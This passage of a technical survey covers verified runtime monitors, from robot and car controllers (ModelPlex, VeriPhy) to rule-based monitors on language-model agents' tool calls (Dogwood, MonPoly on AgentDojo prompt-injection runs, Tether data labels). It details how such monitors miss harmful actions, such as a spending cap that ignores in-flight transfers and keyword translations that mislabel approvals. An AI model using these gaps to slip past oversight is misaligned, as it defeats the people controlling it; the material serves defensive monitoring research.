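*Kani* (2026) reports that projects using Verus, a verifier based on an SMT solver, needed about five lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, Cedar would need nearly 80,000 lines of proof. The Kani verifier requires far fewer annotations but can express fewer properties. The Rust standard library is also only partly verified. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026), volunteers and four verification tools checked 11,970 of 16,748 automatically generated cases for certain kinds of undefined behaviour. Generic functions and concurrency remained difficult, as did keeping proofs up to date with a library released every six weeks.

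The claim that Rust verifiers cannot handle production code is therefore out of date, at least for some kinds of program. The concern about redoing proofs at every release is still reasonable. Cedar still uses the Lean model, Rust code and differential testing, according to Torlak's 2026 account. Nobody has yet shown how much work it would take to verify the Rust authorizer, but its 4,877 lines would be an easier place to start than the whole system.

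### What random testing cannot show

If a fraction $p$ of randomly generated inputs triggers a bug, the probability that $n$ independent tests all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

Cedar's engineers run about 100 million differential tests each night, according to *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026), a summary of a talk by an AWS engineer. If one input in a billion triggers a bug, the tests have about a 10% chance of finding it in one night and a 95% chance within a month. If only one input in $10^{15}$ triggers it, finding it would take about 27,000 years on average. These figures are only a guide, because Cedar's test tool steers its inputs towards code it has not yet run.

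The AWS engine's $10^{15}$ matching decisions are strong evidence that differences are rare. By the same calculation, though, they are statistically compatible with a different decision every four days at a billion requests a second. Attackers also do not choose requests at random, and the first request an attacker tries could be one that no ordinary customer would ever make.

The fraction $p$ depends on the program that generates the inputs. Cedar's team lists nine bugs that their tests missed. Some were in how the parser handles malformed policies. The generators never produced such policies, so $p$ was zero and running more tests would not have found these bugs. Another bug was in the operation that decides whether an item belongs to a group, which many access rules depend on.

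Code coverage measurements can hide such problems. One of Cedar's generators produced policies that reached every line, but many exercised only the error-handling code. In another generator's policies, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". The team wrote a generator for more varied expressions, which reduced this to 9.7%.

### Proofs about the test inputs

The team had found these faults by examining generated policies. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) presents Basalt, a Lean library for proving how often a generator produces certain kinds of input.

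For example, a generator for natural numbers might toss a coin and return 0 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the generator starts again and adds 1 to whatever number it gets. It returns $n$ with probability

$$\mu(n) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}.$$

Earlier tools could prove that this generator is complete, meaning it can produce every natural number. But the average result is only 1, and a number above 30 appears about once in two billion runs. A hundred million tests would have less than a 5% chance of including one, so they would probably miss a bug that affects only numbers that large.

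Basalt interprets the same generator code in two ways. When engineers run tests, the code draws random numbers and returns an input. When they write proofs, Lean treats the code as a function like $\mu$ that gives the probability of each result. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the generator never stops. Engineers can then prove bounds on how often an event occurs, how large the inputs are on average, and how long the generator takes.

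Ng and colleagues describe a generator for trees that stops with probability one half and otherwise generates two smaller trees. It eventually stops with probability 1, but its average running time is infinite, so it occasionally takes extremely long to generate a test. Half its trees are empty, which wastes many tests.

Ng and colleagues used Cedar as one of their case studies. Cedar's existing policy generator had taken about six months to reach a first working version of about 5,400 lines, and had needed changes nearly every month since. They used a language model to rewrite the validator's rules as logical relations and to prove that the two versions agree. Another tool then derived a new generator from the relations, along with proofs that it produces all valid policies and no invalid ones.

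They also proved facts about the new generator's distribution, based on changes that Cedar's developers had repeatedly made to the old generator by hand. One of these facts is about request environments, the combinations of user type, action and resource type for which the validator must check a policy. Too many environments make a test slow, but a test with only one cannot reveal errors in how the validator combines several. The new generator never exceeds a chosen maximum, and it produces more than one environment at least 27% of the time if its settings allow it. The probability that none of twenty tests has more than one is therefore below 0.2%. They also proved limits on how deeply expressions can be nested and on the average number of groups an item belongs to.

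These theorems assume a perfect source of random numbers, which no program can provide. Basalt uses a fast generator written in C, and its developers checked the C code against a Lean model on 1,000 starting values instead of proving that they agree. A bound on the distribution also does not guarantee that the tests will find more bugs, and the Cedar study does not compare how many bugs the two generators find. Work with Basalt exposed 37 bugs in Strata, a language engineers use to verify other programs. Nine of the bugs were in specifications, but there was no older generator to compare Basalt with. The new Cedar generator produces only valid policies, so finding the parser's errors on malformed ones still requires a different kind of test.

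## Monitors around learned controllers: ModelPlex and VeriPhy

When a monitor on a moving robot blocks a command, it needs a safe one to send instead, because otherwise the robot carries on at its previous speed. Amazon's authorization engines need no such fallback, since refusing a request leaves the data unchanged.

In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, an untrusted controller proposes an action, a trusted monitor checks it, and a simple trusted controller takes over if the check fails. Only the monitor and the simple controller have to be correct for the system to be safe, so the untrusted controller can be a neural network or any other program. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that constant braking would be safe, but that a network may learn to balance braking with other goals.

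Simplex does not specify what the monitor should check. Checking the safety rule itself detects a violation too late, because a robot that has broken the rule "do not hit the wall" has already hit it. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the check from a proof about how the system moves.

### A robot and its motion in one program

The method uses differential dynamic logic, in which a single program describes both a controller and its physical environment. Besides ordinary assignments, the program can contain nondeterministic choices and differential equations, which describe how quantities change continuously.

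Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, use the logic to model a robot in a corridor. The robot is at distance $d$ from the nearest obstacle and can change its speed $v$ instantly. Its maximum speed is $V$, and at most $\varepsilon$ seconds pass between decisions. The model is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{ctrl} &= (\mathit{drive} \cup \mathit{stop});\; t := 0 \\
\mathit{drive} &= {?}(d \ge \varepsilon V);\; v := *;\; {?}(0 \le v \le V) \\
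\mathit{stop} &= v := 0 \\
\mathit{plant} &= \{\, d' = -v,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; t \le \varepsilon \,\}
\end{aligned}$$

The sign $\cup$ means the controller may take either branch, a question mark introduces a condition that must hold, and $v := *$ assigns any value to $v$. The robot may therefore drive only if it could travel at full speed until the next decision without reaching the obstacle. In the last line, called the plant, the distance shrinks at rate $v$ while a clock $t$ runs up to $\varepsilon$.

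The safety theorem is

$$d \ge 0 \wedge V \ge 0 \wedge \varepsilon \ge 0 \;\rightarrow\; [(\mathit{ctrl};\mathit{plant})^*]\; d \ge 0 .$$

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The proof needs one invariant for the time between decisions, $d \ge v(\varepsilon - t)$, which means the remaining distance is enough for the rest of the cycle. It holds at the start of a cycle because either $d \ge \varepsilon V \ge \varepsilon v$ or the robot has stopped and the right-hand side is zero. While the robot moves, both sides shrink at the same rate $v$. The right-hand side never becomes negative, so $d \ge 0$ still holds when the next cycle begins. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks such proofs and can usually complete them for models this simple once a person supplies the invariants.

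Because the model allows any speed up to $V$, this one proof covers every controller that stays within the model's limits.

### Reducing the question to arithmetic

When the untrusted controller proposes a command, the monitor has an old state and a proposed new one, whose values we mark with a plus sign. It has to answer the question "Can the model get from the old state to the new one?" In the logic, angle brackets mean "after at least one run", so the question becomes

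$$\langle(\mathit{ctrl};\mathit{plant})^*\rangle\;(d = d^+ \wedge v = v^+ \wedge t = t^+).$$

If the formula holds for a step, the safety proof covers that step. But the formula contains a loop, nondeterministic choices and a differential equation, so it is hard to evaluate while the robot is moving. ModelPlex simplifies it in stages. Each new condition must imply the one before it, so any state change that satisfies the last condition also satisfies the first.

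1. One pass through a loop is a possible run of the loop, so it is enough to check a single pass.
2. The differential equation may run for zero seconds. It can therefore drop out if its condition $t \le \varepsilon$ holds at the start, which leaves only the controller.
3. The choice between driving and stopping becomes an "or", and each question mark becomes an "and".
4. The assignment $v := *$ becomes "there exists a speed $v$". Since $v$ must equal $v^+$, the monitor can use $v^+$ and does not have to search.
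5. The remaining assignments become substitutions, such as 0 for $t$.

The result contains only comparisons and a multiplication:

$$\big((d \ge \varepsilon V \wedge 0 \le v^+ \le V) \,\vee\, v^+ = 0\big) \wedge d^+ = d \wedge t^+ = 0 \wedge \varepsilon \ge 0 \wedge V \ge 0 .$$

The part in large brackets is the rule for driving or stopping. The rest checks that the controller has reset the clock and has not changed the distance reading, and that the constants have sensible values.

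Suppose $V$ is 2 m/s and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 s, so $\varepsilon V$ is 1 m. At a distance of 1.2 m, the monitor accepts any speed up to 2 m/s. At full speed, the robot is still 0.2 m from the obstacle at the next decision, when the monitor will make it stop. At 0.8 m, the monitor rejects every speed except zero, because at 2 m/s the robot could travel 1 m before the next decision.

The monitor also rejects 1.5 m/s at 0.8 m, although the robot would travel only 0.75 m. It is sound but stricter than necessary, because the model requires enough distance for the maximum speed instead of the proposed one. The condition $d \ge \varepsilon v^+$ would allow up to 1.6 m/s at this distance, and the same invariant proves the condition safe. ModelPlex cannot make this improvement itself, because it derives the monitor from the engineer's model.

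Each simplification is a proof step in KeYmaera X, so the monitor, like the code that the refinement calculus produces, needs no separate proof. Mitsch and Platzer also derived controller monitors from larger models of cruise control, a robot that avoids obstacles, and a variable speed limit. These monitors took 2 to 24 seconds to generate and contain 78 to 163 operators. An older version of the method produced a speed limit monitor with 2,452 operators. For several other models, the older version relied on an unverified tool to shorten the formula, so the prover had to check the result again.

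### Checking the physics

The controller monitor assumes that the obstacle stands still. If the obstacle moves, the safety proof no longer applies, so ModelPlex derives a second monitor that compares sensor readings with the model's physics.

The exact condition would be $d^+ = d - v t^+$, but real sensors are never that precise and would set off the alarm constantly. VeriPhy uses the invariant from the proof instead:

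$$0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon \;\wedge\; d^+ \ge v(\varepsilon - t^+).$$

Suppose the robot starts at 1.2 m and drives at 2 m/s. The model predicts a distance of 0.6 m after 0.3 seconds. A reading of 0.5 m would still pass, because the robot needs only 0.4 m for the remaining 0.2 seconds. If someone has pushed a box towards the robot and the reading is 0.3 m, the monitor raises an alarm. But if the reading arrives only at the end of the half-second, the condition is just $d^+ \ge 0$, and the monitor can't warn before the collision.

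After such an alarm, stopping is still sensible, but it is no longer proven to be enough. Mitsch and Platzer therefore describe a third monitor that checks, before each action, whether a limited deviation from the model could lead to an unsafe state before the next decision. This check requires a known limit on the deviation.

A simulated water tank that must not overflow illustrates the difference between the first two monitors. The controller monitor caught a command that would have let in too much water. Later, water flowed in slightly faster than the controller had ordered. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was fine, but the monitor for the physics detected it at the next check. The fallback still prevented an overflow because the disturbance was small.

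### Down to machine code

ModelPlex's formulas use real numbers, which computers can only approximate, and someone still has to write the program that evaluates them. VeriPhy automates these steps and proves them correct.

VeriPhy first builds a sandbox program around the monitor. The sandbox reads the sensors, gets a command from the untrusted controller, and sends either that command or the fallback to the motors. It then reads the sensors again, checks the readings against the physics model, and repeats the cycle.

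Next, VeriPhy replaces each real number with an interval with 32-bit lower and upper bounds. A comparison of intervals can be true, false or unknown. For example, if the distance $d$ is between 0.98 and 1.02 m, the comparison $d \ge 1$ is unknown. VeriPhy uses the fallback unless the check is definitely true. A sum too large for 32 bits becomes infinity instead of wrapping round to a negative number, so VeriPhy avoids the error that let huge payments past the spending limit.

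Finally, VeriPhy produces a program in CakeML, a functional language related to OCaml. CakeML's compiler has a machine-checked proof, in the proof assistant HOL4, that the machine code behaves as the source program does. The CakeML program resolves some choices that the sandbox left open by using the proposed command if the check succeeds and the fallback otherwise.

A chain of theorems connects the machine code to the safety rule:

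| Theorem | What it links | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety | The robot model satisfies $d \ge 0$ | KeYmaera X |
| Sandbox safety | The sandbox, with its monitors and fallback, satisfies it too | KeYmaera X |
| Interval soundness | Every run on intervals matches a run on real numbers | Isabelle |
| Program correctness | The CakeML program follows the sandbox | HOL4 |
| Compiler correctness | The machine code follows the CakeML program | HOL4 |

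Together, they show that the robot stays in a safe state as long as the monitor reports no violation of the physics model, the program does not run out of memory, and the sensor readings are correct.

KeYmaera X itself is mostly outside the trusted base. It exports its proofs, and a separate checker, which Bohrer and colleagues verified in Isabelle, goes through them again. This took 6.5 seconds for the robot. The following remain trusted:

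- the cores of Isabelle and HOL4, and the translation of definitions between them, which the developers did by hand
- the parser that reads the exported proofs
- the solver for real arithmetic, because the checker accepts its results without proof
- the code that connects the program to the sensors and motors
- the separation between the untrusted controller's memory and the monitor's, which a kernel such as seL4 could enforce

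The group's follow-up work, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, uses a constructive logic of games, in which proofs contain programs, to support a wider range of models.

### Tests on a robot and in a simulator

Bohrer and colleagues tested the sandbox on a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 cm/s. Because a cycle could last up to 220 milliseconds, the robot needed at least 5.5 cm of clearance to keep driving. One deliberately faulty controller switched to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor intervened about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

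The robot also stopped when the obstacle moved towards it and followed when the obstacle moved away. In simulation, small sensor errors did not trigger the physics alarm, but large errors and an obstacle that moved maliciously did. The paper's text says the fallback then kept the simulated robot safe, but a caption mentions a collision caused by the environment. The paper also reports no excessive false alarms, but both controllers and the robot were simple, so this is little evidence about faster vehicles.

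In a second study, *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) tested a monitor around a simulated car that accelerates, brakes and drives along curves. The monitor must keep the car close to a given path and within the speed limit at each waypoint. It does not detect obstacles, so avoiding collisions depends on the planner choosing a safe path.

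One theorem establishes safety, and a second establishes that the car can always reach its next waypoint within the speed limits if it is still moving forward and has not passed the waypoint. The second theorem rules out a monitor that is safe only because it traps the car. Proving it took 589 manual interactions with the prover, compared with 279 for safety. Engineers do not need to repeat either proof for a new controller, or for a different vehicle that fits the same model.

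The simulator, AirSim, has its own, more detailed physics. These are results for one automatic controller, which steers in proportion to its deviation from the path, and for amateur human drivers:

| Course | Driver | Average speed | Controller check failed | Physics check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | automatic | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Medium turns | human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41.3% |
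| Tight turns | automatic | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns | human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21.1% |
| Wide, fast curves | automatic | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves | human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

The physics alarms correctly detected that the car had moved in a way the model did not allow, but they were false alarms in the sense that no run violated the safety rule. Bohrer and colleagues write that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. That is true of the automatic controller on the two slower courses, but on the fast one the guarantee was missing about two-thirds of the time, and the safe result there is evidence from testing. A more accurate model would reduce the alarms but would be harder to prove safe. A tolerance wider than the 1 m they used would also reduce them but would let the car stray further from its path.

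### Reinforcement learning under a monitor

None of these controllers was a neural network, but the proofs apply to neural networks too. The sandbox program represents the untrusted controller as an assignment of arbitrary values to the proposed command, so the theorem covers every command that any network could propose, even if an attacker has tampered with the network. Engineers can retrain the network without redoing any proofs. They only have to ensure that it cannot overwrite the monitor's memory and that it produces each command in time, because the model allows at most $\varepsilon$ seconds between decisions.

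In 2018 Nathan Fulton and André Platzer applied ModelPlex to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, can restrict the program to safe actions during and after training. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains how it differs from VeriPhy. A network often gives a probability for each of several actions. If the most probable action is unsafe, VeriPhy uses the fallback, whereas Justified Speculative Control picks the most probable action that passes the check.

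Their own study of a car on a highway shows why this matters. The car travels at speed $v$ behind another with speed $w$. It can always brake at rate $b$ or more, the car in front may brake at up to $B$, and the network decides at least every $T$ seconds. With $L$ for the length of a car, an acceleration $a$ is safe if the distance between the same points on the two cars is greater than

$$L + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{w^2}{2B} + \Big(1 + \frac{a}{b}\Big)\Big(vT + \frac{aT^2}{2}\Big).$$

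The first three terms are the distance the car needs if both cars brake now. The last term adds the distance it covers before its next decision, and the extra braking distance if it has sped up by then. (The formula changes slightly if the car is already braking hard or will stop within $T$ seconds.)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, $L$ is 5 m, $b$ is 5 m/s², $B$ is 8 m/s² and $T$ is one second. Keeping the same speed requires a distance of 68.75 m, and accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 82.15 m. If the cars are 75 m apart and the network ranks accelerating first, a monitor with a braking fallback would slow the car down. Justified Speculative Control would let the car keep its speed if the network ranked that second.

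The two methods also differ when the physics does not fit the model. VeriPhy reports a violation and hands control to an emergency procedure. Justified Speculative Control stops checking actions, since the check no longer guarantees anything, and lets the network act freely. Prebet and colleagues found that the highway simulator departed from their model so often that this rule would have switched off the check in most situations. They relaxed the rule so that the method checks actions whenever the cars' positions and speeds satisfy the invariant from the safety proof.

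### Proving the network safe in advance

The formula that ModelPlex produces can also serve as a specification for the network. A verification tool searches for states that satisfy the invariant but in which the network chooses an action the monitor would reject. If there are none, the network can run without a monitor, which is useful when no safe fallback exists. If the network is retrained, it has to be verified again.

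Prebet and colleagues tried this on the highway car, starting with networks supplied as part of a research challenge. They first found that the "brake" action did not always slow the car. It lowered a target speed by one step, and a second controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. At 10 m/s with a target of 20, "braking" changed the target to 15 and the car accelerated. A monitor that used this action as its fallback could have caused the crash it was meant to prevent, even with a valid proof, because the proof applied only to the written description of the car.

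They therefore trained a new network with direct control of the brakes. The verification tool, NCubeV, took 3.6 hours and showed that the network was unsafe. The states it found led to 538 examples of crashes in the simulator's default setting, including at least one that braking could have avoided. Verifying a second network, which they describe as improved, took 1.9 hours and produced 4,852 examples. These results show that neither network should drive without a monitor. The counts do not measure how often either network would crash on an ordinary trip, because the tool searches for failures instead of sampling typical traffic.

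### When a network measures the distance

A monitor can work regardless of how a network chooses its actions, but it depends on the distance reading. The theorems about VeriPhy assume that sensor readings are correct. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, that untrusted network becomes part of the trusted base.

Suppose the robot with a maximum speed of 2 m/s is 0.8 m from a box, but the network estimates 1.2 m. The controller monitor allows full speed, and the robot hits the box after 0.4 seconds. The physics monitor does not detect the error if the estimate stays 0.4 m too high, because the readings still shrink at the expected rate. It would detect a sudden change, such as when the network failed to detect a box until it was 0.3 m away, but by then the robot may be unable to avoid the box.

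Engineers can allow for a limited measurement error. Mitsch and Platzer do this in a version of their water tank, where the measured level may differ from the true level by up to $u$. For the robot, the condition for driving would become $d - u \ge \varepsilon V$. With an error of up to 0.2 m, the robot would have to measure at least 1.2 m instead of 1 m. The proof then applies to the true distance again, provided the error never exceeds $u$.

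People can measure the worst-case error of a laser sensor. The one on the small robot was off by at most 3 cm, but it detected only about 94% of obstacles, and no margin for error helps with an obstacle that the sensor misses completely. The worst-case error is much harder to establish for a network that interprets images, because its errors depend on the picture's content, and testing it on a million pictures does not limit its error on the next one. A separate sensor that doesn't rely on learning can give the monitor the distance while the network uses the camera to steer. This works for distances, but enforcing a rule such as "give way to pedestrians" requires recognizing pedestrians.

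The experiments above did not test this problem. AirSim did not simulate sensor errors, and the network in the highway experiment received the other cars' positions and speeds as numbers.

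## Rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

The robot's monitor relied on a sensor to measure the distance. A monitor around a language-model agent can often do without one, because the agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that send e-mail, move money or edit files. Each call reaches the monitor as a record with a name and arguments, for example `transfer_funds(toAccount: "B-204", amount: 2000)`. The tool's developer has already declared that `amount` is a whole number, so a rule can compare it with a cap, as the spending limit did.

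An agent's text is much harder to judge by rule than its tool calls. "Payment done" and "Your supplier should have the money by Friday" may describe the same transfer, and a rule that looks for certain words will miss other wordings. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) therefore proposes checking the sequence of an agent's actions, which does not depend on wording. A few rules about text are formal, such as a ban on sixteen-digit card numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of a misleading answer or bad medical advice. Guardrails against those usually rely on another learned model.

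AWS places its rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. According to AWS, this approach scales only if people can reason about the rules more easily than about the agent.

Some tool calls have less structure than a transfer. An argument may be the body of an e-mail or a shell command that runs a whole program. The monitor can then identify which tool the agent called but cannot determine what the call will do.

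### Dogwood: rules about earlier calls

Cedar, Amazon's authorization policy language, evaluates each request on its own. A Cedar policy can forbid a transfer of more than 1,000 dollars, but it cannot require that someone approve the transfer first. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's past actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and that a forbid policy still overrides a permit policy.

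Dogwood rules refer to three kinds of event, which AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines for each tool. A request event records a call that the engine has authorized, with its arguments. A response event records that the tool finished successfully and adds the results. An error event records that the engine refused the call or that the tool failed.

The main operators are:

- `formerly`, which is true if a matching event occurred within a given time
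- `since`, which is true if a condition has held ever since a matching event
- `count` and `sum`, which count matching events or add up one of their fields

AWS's rules draw on metric first-order temporal logic, the logic that VeriMon monitors. One rule permits a transfer only if the agent looked up an account within the past hour and the lookup returned the account number used in the transfer. This stops an agent from sending money to an account number that it made up. Another rule limits each approval to one transfer by requiring that no transfer has finished since the latest approval.

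A Cedar request names a user or agent, an action and a resource, and carries a context, which is a record of further facts. Dogwood's interpreter first evaluates the temporal condition on the history and writes the answer into the context, so Cedar's engine does not have to handle temporal conditions. If the agent has looked up the account, the context might contain `looked_up = true`, and the Cedar rule only has to check that value.

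### A cap that counts the wrong events

With `sum`, the spending limit becomes a Dogwood rule. In slightly simplified syntax, a cap of 5,000 dollars a day is:

```
forbid (principal, action == transfer_funds, resource)
when temporal {
  exists total.
    (sum amt for amt, t where
      formerly within 24h
        (transfer_funds::request{amount: amt} && tp(t))) == total
    && total > 5000
};
```

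The variable `t` is the point in the history at which the request occurred. It distinguishes two payments of the same amount, as the payment number does in VeriMon's version of the rule.

Suppose the agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same time. InfoQ relates AWS's comparison of this rule with one that sums responses instead of requests:

| Request | Finished transfers plus this one | Decision | All requests, including this one | Decision |
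|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | allow | 2,000 | allow |
| Second | 2,000 | allow | 4,000 | allow |
| Third | 2,000 | allow | 6,000 | refuse |

The engine decides on all three transfers before any of them has finished, so the sum of responses is zero each time. All three go through, and 6,000 dollars leave the account.

Concurrent requests could also exceed the spending limit in the Java version, but only if it started one request before finishing another. Here the engine can exceed the cap even when it decides requests one at a time, because the rule does not count payments in progress. An interpreter fully proved correct would enforce the rule as written and allow all three transfers. Only validation can find the mistake, for example by running the rule on a trace with overlapping calls.

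The rule is sound, but summing requests also makes it stricter than necessary. If the bank rejects the first transfer after the engine has authorized it, the request still counts towards the cap, so the engine would refuse a third transfer although only 2,000 dollars had left the account.

Some rules must check the history for responses rather than requests. AWS gives the example of a cool-down, which forbids a transfer if another finished within the past minute. The history includes the request that the engine is currently evaluating, so a cool-down based on requests would match that request and refuse every transfer.

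It also matters whether a rule allows a total equal to its limit. AWS's sample budget rule refuses a transfer when the total reaches 3,000, so it refuses the third of three transfers of 1,000. The Java spending limit approves a total equal to its cap. Either choice is reasonable, but an administrator who reads "a budget of 3,000" could expect the wrong one.

### What Dogwood gives up, and who checks the interpreter

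InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar because Cedar's SMT-based tools cannot analyse policy sets with temporal conditions.

This is probably because Dogwood passes its answers to Cedar as separate true-or-false values in the context. Suppose one rule requires an approval within the past hour and another requires one within the past two hours. Any history that satisfies the first rule also satisfies the second, but a solver given only the current request cannot rule out the first value being true and the second false. To analyse such rules properly, a tool would have to reason about all possible histories.

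Cedar's theorems still apply to the last step of each decision, but they don't cover the part that fills in the context, which has much weaker support. AWS published Dogwood's reference interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production. Customers use Dogwood through a service called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes how that service behaves but doesn't mention a proof or test of its evaluator. Since Dogwood builds on VeriMon's logic, differential testing against VeriMon would be an obvious way to check it.

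In this service, a condition can look back at most 24 hours, so it cannot express a monthly budget, and each policy may contain at most three temporal operators. The history covers a single session, so totals do not carry over between sessions, and AWS does not recommend limits on these totals as a hard control on everything a caller does. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends all active sessions, because AWS does not want to apply new rules to a history recorded under the old ones. Administrators can first run a policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, much as AWS first ran its new authorization engine as a shadow.

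Anyone who runs Dogwood outside this service also has to build a reliable event log, which is part of the trusted base. The timestamps must be correct, the events must be authentic, and different customers' histories must stay separate.

### Temporal rules on recorded runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well temporal rules detect harmful behaviour in existing benchmarks. They used recorded runs rather than running an agent themselves. They converted the tool calls into formal events and gave these to MonPoly, the unverified monitor that shares VeriMon's logic.

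Their recordings came mainly from two benchmarks. AgentDojo contains banking, travel, chat and office tasks, and in many runs an attacker has planted instructions in the data the agent reads. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful action. The team also used R-Judge, which contains 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

The five rules all have the same form. Each names a class of risky action and requires an earlier approval. For destructive actions such as deleting a file, the rule is

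$$\mathit{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \mathit{approved}(a).$$

The other four cover switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating or configuring a device. The results were:

| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | contains no harmless runs |
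| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

For AgentDojo, a run counts as harmful if the attack succeeded. In 1,012 harmful runs, the first alarm came before the last harmful call, so a preventing monitor could have intervened early. In another 342, the first alarm came only at that call.

The pattern seen with GPT-4o, an old model, was similar for the 22 models whose undefended runs AgentDojo includes. Detection rates ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and false-alarm rates from 16.7% to 34.8%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs that a person should review, but not for blocking calls automatically. The detection rate was low on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records involve things like bad advice or disclosure of private information, which leave no sign in the sequence of tool calls.

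### What the traces leave out

None of AgentDojo's 6,899 recorded GPT-4o runs contains an explicit approval, so the condition after the arrow is never true and each rule flags every action of its class, as a list of keywords would. This, rather than temporal logic, causes the false alarms. The effect is clearest in the banking tasks, where the rules flag 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is a banking assistant's normal work.

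Better extraction of events would not help, since an AgentDojo run contains only one message from the user, at the start. The user never gets a chance to approve anything. As a comparison, Kekatos and colleagues looked at τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent must ask the user to confirm changes:

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
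| Runs with an approval before the critical action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

Approvals are therefore common when the setting allows for them. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot measure detection. AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge do not record real times, so the team could test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" only on logs it had written itself. These tests show that MonPoly can check such rules, but not how often the rules would be useful.

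More specific rules worked better when the traces contained relevant history. One rule flags a transfer only if the recipient does not appear in earlier account data. In the banking tasks, it reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% compared with flagging every transfer, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because there were only 25 harmless banking runs. Across 700 harmless runs from many models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. The reduction is good evidence for the specific rule, but the absence of new false alarms was guaranteed, because adding a condition to a rule cannot make it flag more transfers.

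This rule is only as reliable as the monitor's way of deciding which recipients are known, since outsiders can write some of the text in a trace. Kekatos and colleagues therefore defined a stricter version, which counts a recipient as known only if it appears in the result of a lookup the agent made. AWS's rule about account numbers works the same way. On the recorded runs, the stricter version produced the same number of detections and false alarms as the original, so testing on ordinary traces alone cannot show which definition is safer.

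To make such rules testable, the team proposes that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and after the action.

### From raw calls to formal events

The formula refers to events such as $\mathit{destructive}(a)$, but a trace contains tool names such as `delete`, so a program has to translate the names into events. Kekatos and colleagues used keywords to do this. In one STAC run, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The program dropped the first two calls and translated the third into an approval and the fourth into a destructive action. MonPoly raised no alarm, which is correct for the two events it received. But the program recognised the approval from the tool's name alone, and the event does not show whether anyone confirmed the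 deletion, or who.

Keyword matching also causes simpler mistakes. The pattern "ack", meant to identify approvals, matched tools for the chat program Slack. Some read-only tools counted as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%, without any change to the rules or the monitor.

Even the corrected translation fully agreed with human labels for only 47 of 54 tool names. Across four translations, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%. In 136 of the STAC runs, the last action belonged to none of the five classes, so the monitor could not flag it.

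Kekatos and colleagues also ran the STAC events through VeriMon, DejaVu and their own reference program, and all three raised the same 347 alarms as MonPoly. This is strong evidence that the monitors evaluated the formula correctly, but all four received the same translated events, so their agreement cannot reveal a mistake in the translation. For these agents, the choice of translation changed the results by up to 18 percentage points, while the choice between a verified and an unverified monitor made no difference.

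### Tether: labels that follow the data

Keywords are no use for monitoring an agent that works through a command line. A command such as "run this Python script" may read, copy or send any number of files, and its text doesn't show which. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor from Google DeepMind for such agents that observes what a command does instead of inferring it from the command's text.

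Tether gives every file a label, such as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order of strictness. When the agent copies data, the label goes with it. In the team's example, an inventory file is Sensitive, a report is Public, and a rule permits uploads only of Public files:

| Command | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory into the report | allow | Sensitive |
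| Upload the report | refuse | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor without memory would have to treat them alike. Tether refuses the third because the report now contains the inventory.

The monitor stores a label $\sigma(r)$ for each resource $r$ and a label $T$ for everything the agent has seen so far. The sign $\sqcup$ means the stricter of two labels. The most important updates, in slightly simplified form, are

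$$\begin{aligned}
\text{read } r:\quad & T' = T \sqcup \sigma(r) \\
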